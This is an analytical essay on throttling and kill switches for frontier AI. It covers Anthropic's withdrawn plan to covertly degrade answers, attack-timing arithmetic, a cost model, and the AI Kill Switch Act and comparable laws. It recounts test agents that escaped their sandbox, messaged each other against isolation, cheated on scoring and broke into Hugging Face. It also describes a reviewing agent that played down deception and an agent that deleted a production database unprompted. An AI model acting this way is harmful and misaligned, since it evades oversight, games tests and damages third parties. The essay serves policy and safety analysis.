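Anthropic originally planned to make Fable's answers less effective, without telling users, on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card, which said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or apply a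 small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers that might not have adequate safeguards. It also cited national security, saying it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Critics objected most to the secrecy. In Fortune's (2026) summary, they thought a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's.

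Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to develop because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change on June 11. Flagged requests of this type now visibly fall back to Opus 5, and software customers receive a reason for the refusal.

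The original plan was a capability restriction, not a throttle. Users could have received as many answers as before, at the same speed, but of lower quality. This is especially risky for anyone who depends on the model. Software can detect a refusal or a long delay and switch to a backup, but a plausible answer that is slightly wrong would not trigger the switch. A researcher might spend weeks on a failed experiment without suspecting that the model caused the failure.

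O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder during an attack, so that they can learn who the intruder is and what they want. That could justify watching a suspect account without telling its owner. It is a much weaker argument for secretly giving worse answers to every request on a subject, since many of the people asking will have done nothing wrong.

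## When slowing a model reduces harm

A dangerous model is still dangerous when it runs slowly. Throttling helps only if the model does less damage at the lower speed, or if people use the delay to stop it. The argument for throttling in an emergency therefore rests on four premises:

1. Harm grows with the amount of work the model does.
2. The limit reaches the dangerous work.
3. Throttling costs less than a shutdown.
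4. People use the time they gain.

All four can be true of a spam campaign and false of a break-in that takes ten minutes.

### Harm that builds up and harm that comes at once

Some harm grows with each output a model produces. Suppose criminals use a model to send a million fraudulent messages a day, and one recipient in 10,000 loses money. That makes 100 victims a day. A throttle that cuts the volume by 90% would reduce that to ten, even if nobody ever finds the criminals.

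Other harm comes from completing a single task. An agent breaking into a water company's network may do little damage until it controls the pumps. Throttling the agent delays that moment but doesn't reduce the damage that follows, so it helps only if someone stops the agent before then.

Suppose the break-in takes 3.6 million tokens and the agents working on it process 1,000 tokens a second, so they finish in an hour. A security team that needs four hours to respond would be three hours late. At a tenth of the speed, the same task takes ten hours, and the team has six hours to spare. But a task of 360,000 tokens takes only an hour even at the lower speed, so the agents would still finish before the team could respond.

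| Length of task | Time at full speed | Time at a tenth of the speed | Does a four-hour response stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 tokens | 6 minutes | 1 hour | No |
| 3.6 million tokens | 1 hour | 10 hours | Only with the throttle |
| 36 million tokens | 10 hours | 100 hours | Yes, even without it |

If v is the normal speed, f the fraction of it that remains and R the response time, the throttle changes the outcome only for a task whose length L satisfies

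fvR < L < vR

In the example, that means tasks of 1.44 million to 14.4 million tokens. If the team could respond in one hour, the range would be 360,000 to 3.6 million. A faster team can stop shorter tasks, and it can stop more of the long ones without the throttle.

The throttle will usually start late, because someone has to notice the problem first. If the team's four hours start when the throttle does, only the work remaining at that point matters. After 36 minutes at full speed, the one-hour task has 1.44 million tokens left, which take exactly four hours at the lower speed. If the throttle starts later, the agents finish before the team does.

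Agents also spend time waiting for other software, and a limit on the model doesn't slow that part. Suppose the agents' tools account for 48 minutes of the hour and the model for 12. A tenfold slowdown stretches the model's 12 minutes to two hours, so the whole task takes 2 hours 48 minutes instead of ten hours, and the four-hour response would come too late.

### What security tests show

Some of the best public figures on how long dangerous tasks take come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).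 The models worked without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Median time if ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 | 17.8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 6.4 days |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken a little over two days, long enough for most security teams to act on an alarm. This estimate simply multiplies the run time by ten, since AISI compared different models but did not test them at different speeds. The real delay would be shorter if the agents spent much of their time waiting for tools.

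AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on a defended company could fail or take longer, which would leave more time for a response.

Other dangerous tasks are much shorter. In an AISI test published in April 2026, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program operates without its original code. AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours, according to the South Korean news outlet Digital Today. If the model ran ten times slower, it would still finish in about 1 hour 44 minutes.

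A model's token limit seems to affect whether it succeeds, as well as how soon. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its earlier network test, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines. The website gentic.news, which summarized AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos second-hand, reports that the token limit appeared to hold the models back more than their reasoning did. They might have done better still with a higher limit.

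If a model needs a certain number of tokens to complete a harmful task, a rate limit delays completion, while a cap on total tokens per task may prevent it. The cap would also stop long, legitimate jobs such as rewriting a large program.

Both kinds of limit become less effective as models improve. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model needed 36% of the time at a similar cost per hour. To get the same delay from it, a provider would have to cut its speed by another 64%.

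### Whether the limit reaches the dangerous work

The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, which would not stand out among business customers. A monthly spending cap of $500, like the one on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, would pay for nearly three such attacks. A throttle aimed at the heaviest users could miss the attacker, and an attacker who reaches a per-account cap can open more accounts.

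Attackers can also switch to another model. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that models with downloadable weights trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months. If the current gap holds, downloadable models will match GPT-6.2 Astra's December result between April and July 2027. Throttling a hosted model therefore delays criminals by a few months at most, and only for abilities that downloadable models still lack.

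Switching to a competitor's model matters less when the danger is a malfunctioning agent, because the company running the agent presumably wants it to stop and has no reason to switch.

A poorly targeted limit can hinder the people responding to an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines. A throttle on all security-related requests would have the same weakness as those filters, though it would slow investigators rather than block them.

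Providers can target throttling more precisely if they already judge which accounts are risky. OpenAI refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. It could use the same assessment to decide which accounts to slow, so that most other customers would keep full speed.

### When throttling is the best choice

Whether throttling is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is. A simple model can compare it with doing nothing and with shutting the system down. It uses five quantities:

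- H is the harm per hour if the danger is real and nobody acts.
- S is the value per hour of the service to its users.
- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- k is the share of the harm that remains under throttling.
- c is the share of the service's value that throttling destroys.

A shutdown, in this model, prevents all the harm and loses all the value. The expected cost of each choice per hour is then:

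| Choice | Expected harm | Lost value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | pH | 0 | pH |
| Throttle | pkH | cS | pkH + cS |
| Shut down | 0 | S | S |

Throttling beats doing nothing when pkH + cS is less than pH, which rearranges to

p(1 − k)H > cS

In words, the harm it is expected to prevent has to exceed the value it destroys. A shutdown beats throttling when S is less than pkH + cS, or

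pkH > (1 − c)S

Here the harm that would continue under throttling outweighs the value that throttling would save. Throttling is therefore the best of the three when p lies between two thresholds:

cS / ((1 − k)H) < p < (1 − c)S / (kH)

The lower threshold has to be below the upper one. Cancelling S and H leaves c/(1 − k) < (1 − c)/k. Multiplying out gives ck < 1 − c − k + ck, and so

c + k < 1

If c + k is 1 or more, throttling is never the best choice, whatever the probability of danger, p. The provider should do nothing when p is below S/H and shut the model down when p is above S/H.

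With illustrative values of H = 50 and S = 10 (in any common unit), k = 0.1 and c = 0.6, throttling is best when p is between about 13% and 80%. When p is 30%, for example, the expected loss per hour is 15 from doing nothing, 10 from a shutdown and 7.5 from throttling.

The range depends heavily on how well the throttle works:

| Harm that remains (k) | Value destroyed (c) | Throttling is best when p is |
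|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | Between 13% and 80% |
| 30% | 60% | Between 17% and 27% |
| 40% | 60% | Never |
| 10% | 30% | Above 7% |

The condition c + k < 1 means that a throttle can be the best choice only if it cuts harm by a larger proportion than value. Suppose a provider refuses nine in ten requests at random, and harm and value are both proportional to the number of requests. Then 10% of the harm remains and 90% of the value is lost, so c + k is exactly 1 and the throttle is no better than the better of the other two options.

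Slowing a model can reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces value. A provider can slow suspicious accounts first, or serve the most valuable requests first, so that losing 90% of requests loses only 60% of the value. A delay that ruins a fast-moving fraud may barely affect a company summarising documents overnight. Harm can also grow faster than the amount of work, for instance when many agents together achieve what none could alone.

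Throttling fails the test for tasks that finish before anyone responds. Nearly all the harm still happens, so k is close to 1 and c + k is too large even when c is small. If the break-in at the water company took only 360,000 tokens, for example, the provider would have to either do nothing or shut the model down.

Severe dangers justify a shutdown on weaker evidence. If H is 5,000 instead of 50 and the other numbers stay the same, throttling is best only for probabilities between about 0.13% and 0.8%. At 1%, the provider should already shut the model down.

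The model leaves out a good deal. Nobody will know p or H precisely in an emergency, and S would have to include any deaths the shutdown itself causes, such as at a hospital with no backup. The model also treats each hour separately, so it omits the value of what people learn while the throttle is in force. If they can quickly find out whether the danger is real, throttling for an hour and then deciding may be better than committing to either extreme. The extra hour has this value only if someone is investigating.

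### How much people can review

An agent can produce text much faster than anyone can read it. At 100 tokens a second, one agent produces roughly 4,500 words a minute, while a person reads about 250. A tenfold slowdown cuts the output to 450 words a minute, still nearly twice what one reader can manage. Reading the output of 700 agents at the reduced speed would take about 1,260 people reading continuously.

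Three outside researchers faced this problem in summer 2026, when they studied the AI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing them. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

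If the records averaged two million tokens, the three researchers would have needed more than 20 years of full-time work to read them all. They gave most of the analysis to other AI agents instead, using about $400,000 worth of computing credit. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another played down deceptive behaviour in the record it was reviewing. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had lied to them.

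Hugging Face had an easier job because it was reconstructing what the attackers did, not why. Its AI tools analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which would usually take days.

A throttle therefore won't let people read everything a model does. The extra time is more useful for narrower jobs, such as investigating an alarm, changing stolen passwords or deciding whether to stop a system. Investigators may also need a lot of AI capacity. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, ten times the published limit for its largest GPT-6 Astra customers. A throttle on every use of GPT-5.6 Sol would have slowed the investigation too.

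### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI used to measure how dangerous its models were. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR attributes the rest to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do.

The test included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 1,200 of them did so. Some came to believe that Hugging Face's systems held clues about how the test was scored. Around 700 took part in the attack on those systems.

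The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal software library | OpenAI staff looked into an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
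| July 4–7 | Overloaded the library until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | – |
| July 11–12 | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and gained wide control in under 13 hours | – |
| July 13 | Got into private source code | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 16 | – | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, not knowing who was behind it |
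| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the connection and stopped the tests |
| July 25 | – | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the research model |

OpenAI had cut the agents off from direct use of the internet and given each one a budget of reasoning tokens. But some budgets were large enough for many days of work, far beyond anything its products allow. The budgets also did not limit the project as a whole, because agents could pass work to each other. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to a newer agent with much more budget left, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

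OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the message board. This is evidence for giving agents less time, though the difficult or impossible tasks they were given also contributed. Less time would have made the test less useful, however, because its purpose was to find out what the models could do with plenty of time.

If the agents had run at a tenth of their speed, the 13 hours from the first command to wide control would have become 130, or more than five days. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, when they would have been between a quarter and a half of the way through. A slowdown could have prevented much of the damage to Hugging Face.

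Throttling would have helped OpenAI less, because the company didn't connect its agents with the break-in until nine days after it began. Even at a tenth of the speed, the agents would have finished by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also saw models escaping in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, and let the evaluation continue. The staff had plenty of time but didn't recognise what these warning signs meant.

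A slowdown could even have hidden the agents' takeover of the software library. OpenAI discovered the takeover because the agents used the library so heavily that it failed on July 4. With a tenth of the traffic, it might have kept working.

Something like an accidental throttle occurred early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but doesn't know why. Attacker actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But on July 13, with activity at 15% of its peak, the remaining agents changed a private source-code repository. The earlier agents had already gained access, so a small number of further actions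 could still do serious damage.

Limits on customers would not have stopped any of this. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol had customers, because OpenAI had released it widely on July 9, two days before the break-in, but slowing their access would not have slowed the copies being tested. OpenAI could have slowed those copies only by limiting the number of agents in each test, their total token budget or the hardware assigned to research.

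The law might not have applied to them either. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the research model.

For an internal test like this one, stopping would usually have been better than slowing. No customer depends on the test, so S is small. If S were 0.5 instead of 10 in the earlier example, a shutdown would become the best choice once the probability of danger passed 4%. The June 27 alert, which showed agents using the software library to reach other parts of the network, would probably have met that threshold.

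OpenAI's new procedure is similar. The company now monitors agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

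Stopping a model quickly also requires knowing where all its copies are. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On July 29 it found another version still running. It is now developing tools that can halt tests across the company by the type of task, agent or workload.

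## What existing and proposed laws require

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. It would let regulators decide whether companies must also be able to slow those models. Most summaries omit this distinction. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lists the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system among the bill's requirements. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes the bill in much the same way.

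### What regulators must require, and what they must only consider

The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), write the rules. The first rule would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with a new one every year after that. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has two lists of powers. The secretary "shall by rule require" companies to have every power on one list, but only "shall consider" requiring those on the other.

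| Must require the ability to | Must consider requiring the ability to |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | Throttle or otherwise alter the inference rate, user access or compute allocation |
| End user access | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Suspend access for accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk | Suspend the model |
| Shut the model down | Shut the model down |
| | Move work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version |

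If CISA left throttling out of the rule, it would have to explain why, because US courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a factor that Congress told it to weigh. CISA could meet that requirement with a reasonable explanation, such as cost. The rule comes up for renewal every year, so a later secretary could add throttling or drop it.

The bill does require one kind of throttling, which is suspending selected accounts while the model keeps running for everyone else. A company that could suspend an account but not halve its rate limit would still comply. In practice every large provider can do both, so the lack of a broader requirement matters more for measures that providers don't already use every day, such as capping total use of the service or running the model on less hardware while maintaining service for hospitals.

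Either the company or the secretary could identify the accounts, and the risk could be as small as a breach of the company's own terms of service. Read literally, though, the clause requires only that the company be able to suspend those accounts, not that it suspend everyone the secretary names.

Within 180 days, CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, but they wouldn't have to cover throttling. The first rule could bind companies up to three months before CISA publishes those standards.

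### A credible risk or an incident

The graduated measures and the emergency orders have different triggers. The graduated measures would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The bill doesn't specify who judges that evidence, or whether a company would have to act on it. Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a covered incident "has occurred".

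Supporters sometimes blur the two. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes orders against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Under the bill's wording, a risk alone isn't enough. If agents were halfway through breaking into a water company, the provider could throttle them at once, but the secretary could order nothing until something had happened that met the definition of a covered incident. That definition covers four kinds of event:

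- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

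The bill requires actual harm only for the event involving deaths or economic damage, so an order could come fairly early. Its examples of lost control include a model that alters safety restrictions without permission, obtains its own weights, or disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting. Agents working on the water company's network might well do one of these things before they reached the pumps.

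The same breadth could cover small mishaps. Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then replied that it had decided to do so on its own. The damage was presumably far below $100 million, but the agent arguably pursued a goal that nobody had given it. If the agent ran on a covered model, the company would have to report the event, and the secretary could issue an order. A milder order would be useful in such a case, because shutting down a model used by millions over one lost database would be far out of proportion.

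Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That may be soon enough for investigators to learn from the incident, but it is far too late to stop an attack that takes hours. Moran has introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, with a seven-day deadline. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

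### Could the secretary order a throttle?

An emergency order can require "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That action "may include" using any of the powers that companies must have, listed in the left-hand column of the table. The order clause doesn't mention the graduated list, but Tom's Hardware describes the emergency power as following a framework that begins with throttling, and the sponsors say the secretary could order a slowdown.

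They may well be right, because "may include" in a statute usually introduces examples and leaves room for others. The order also has to be proportionate, which would be difficult if the secretary could choose only between different ways of stopping access.

A company that wanted to resist could point out that the drafters wrote "throttling" one subsection earlier but then referred only to the other list. A court might infer that they left it out on purpose. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the department's view would carry less weight than before.

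The broader reading is more natural, mainly because of the word "proportionate". But even if the law allows the secretary to order a throttle, the company may be unable to carry it out. If CISA had never required the ability to cut a model's hardware by 40% while protecting emergency services, a company could truthfully say it had no way to do so. Congress could settle the legal question by adding a reference to the graduated list, and could fix the practical problem by moving throttling into the list of required powers.

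### From order to appeal

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records) | As soon as practicable |
| Company notifies operators and users of the order and how it may affect them | As soon as practicable |
| Company confirms that it has carried out the order | As soon as practicable |
| Secretary verifies this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review | After the confirmation, with no set date |
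| Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order | No set date |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | Within 48 hours of the order |
| Secretary decides on that request | Within five days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | Within 60 days of the order |

The duty to preserve the weights would bar a company from responding to an order by destroying the model. It would also keep evidence for investigators, as the sponsors intend.

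A petition for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If the company petitions at the last moment and the secretary never answers, it will have obeyed for a week before learning that it lost. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, and after 48 hours the company can no longer petition, even if it has since fixed the fault. These are serious omissions because a throttle is meant to be temporary. The secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, as Commerce did with its June export order, but the bill wouldn't require the secretary to do so.

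Only the company can appeal under the bill. A hospital that loses access to its model would get a notice but no hearing, and would need another legal basis to sue.

Ordinary violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. But a company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and could in theory make more money by defying a shutdown order and paying the fine than by complying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine. The company would lose less revenue from a throttle than from a shutdown,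 so it would have less reason to resist a throttle.

The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. It also makes the non-public information that companies submit exempt from open-records laws. Unless the department or Congress published the details, outsiders might never find out whether a throttle had worked.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

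A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a model, or a system that includes one, and offers it to others, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

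Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that this is broader than state laws in one respect, because it includes companies that build systems on top of a frontier model. The revenue test would still exclude almost all of them, but it might include a cloud company that resells a popular model. That makes sense, because on a service like Amazon Bedrock the cloud company enforces the limits.

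If "such technology" means a particular model, the revenue test could regularly exempt the newest and most capable models, because developers now replace their leading models every few months. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so Anthropic earned nothing from it in 2025. On a literal reading, the law would not have applied to Fable 5 at any time in 2026, however many people used it. A regulator could treat a whole family of models as one technology, but the bill doesn't define it that way. The cost test could also exempt a model that is no safer than before. If cloud prices halved, a model that would cost $150 million to train today would cost $75 million and no longer be covered.

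CISA could fix some of this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. It would have to consider models' capabilities, how companies deploy them and release their weights, national security, and the burden on small businesses.

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind the suspension of Anthropic's models in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July. It isn't clear that the secretary could have issued an order in either case. The jailbreak that led to the June suspension came from researchers' tests, and nobody reported any deaths or large losses. The government would have had to argue that Fable's answers amounted to a loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in came out of a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

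### Where the bill stands

The bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3. If it hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

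Lieu will be in a stronger position to do that, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party takes control of the House in January. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on December 1 Lieu also outlined plans for a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure. He said Congress should set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, since specific requirements could soon need revision. That preference would explain why the current bill leaves throttling to CISA.

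### How other laws compare

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they reduce catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

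SB 53 doesn't require throttling or shutdown, but it does penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company would have to slow a model only under the conditions its framework promised, so it could avoid the duty by leaving that promise out. The law uses the same $500 million revenue figure as the federal bill, but applies it to the whole company and its affiliates, so a large developer's new model is covered even if it has no sales history.

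New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Like SB 53, it does not list restrictions that a developer must be able to impose on a deployed model.

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. The article doesn't mention throttling, but a rate limit or a narrower set of users would count both as restricting availability and as reducing risk. The Commission may first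 hold talks with the provider, and it can make any commitments from those talks binding.

Article 93 calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in the US bill. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 doesn't require an incident to have happened first.

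The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. Its examples of safety measures include releasing a model first to vetted users, then widening access as monitoring shows how people use it. This restricts user access, but providers normally plan it before release.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a rival approach to overseeing frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. None of those subjects involves throttling, so a state law requiring it might survive. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal rules to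 be a minimum that states can exceed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover throttling, but the steps announced so far don't commit anyone to it.

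| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require a measure short of shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Yes, the ability to suspend selected users; other throttling is up to CISA |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only what a company promises in its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Only what a company promises in its own framework |
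| EU AI Act | In force, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Not in advance, but the Commission can demand a restriction |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House | Not in the areas it would reserve from the states |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not in the steps announced so far |

### Does a kill switch make models less secure?

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, calls the required controls a backdoor that attackers would try to use. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993, with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in it. O'Grady accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk rather than the secrecy of messages. But if banks and power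 grids come to depend on AI agents, attackers could disrupt them by using the kill switch to turn those agents off.

The main reply is that the switch already exists, as Anthropic's suspension of two models in June showed. Under the bill, the secretary would send an order to the company, which would carry it out with its own systems, so the government would not have direct control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building their own emergency brakes.

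That reply is convincing for existing controls but less so for new ones. To comply with the bill, a company might connect many separate controls to a single system that can stop everything at once, which would give attackers a valuable target. Throttling creates a similar risk, since an intruder who can set limits can cause an outage without touching the model. The secretary would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when deciding on the graduated measures, but the bill doesn't require companies to secure the controls.

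Two other critics doubt the switch would work when it was needed. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), they imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Axios likewise notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them.

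But a control that fails in the worst case can still be useful in milder ones, and it is compatible with all the alternatives these critics prefer. Companies also can't assume they will be able to stop a model, as OpenAI showed in July when it overlooked a version of its research model.

O'Grady also warns that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can have it turned off. The June order had already given them that reason to avoid it, even without a kill switch law. A law that included a milder option than a shutdown might reassure them, if officials used it.

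### How much discretion would officials have?

O'Grady also objected in CyberScoop that CISA would have far too much freedom to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) similarly object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill switch proposals in general leave unclear who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

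Lieu responds by comparing the bill with what happened in June, when Commerce used an export law that had no defined risk thresholds and, in his words, "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". War on the Rocks similarly blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the jailbreak claim and imposing proportionate remedies. The bill would at least name a responsible official, define the incidents, require a proportionate response and let the company go to court. Lieu also points out that US agencies already order recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and unsafe cars.

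The critics still have a point about the details. The secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and then hear the first appeal against it. The phrase "pursues a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe many ordinary software failures. Because the graduated list isn't mandatory, the secretary might be able to order a stop but have no tested way to order anything less, which is the problem Lieu complains of. Requiring the ability to throttle would reduce that danger, as would an expiry date for each order.

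### Are revenue and training cost good measures of danger?

O'Grady considers cost and revenue poor guides to how dangerous a rogue agent is. A cheap model with downloadable weights and no safeguards could do more harm than an expensive one behind a gateway. Revenue reflects how widely people use a model more than what it can do.

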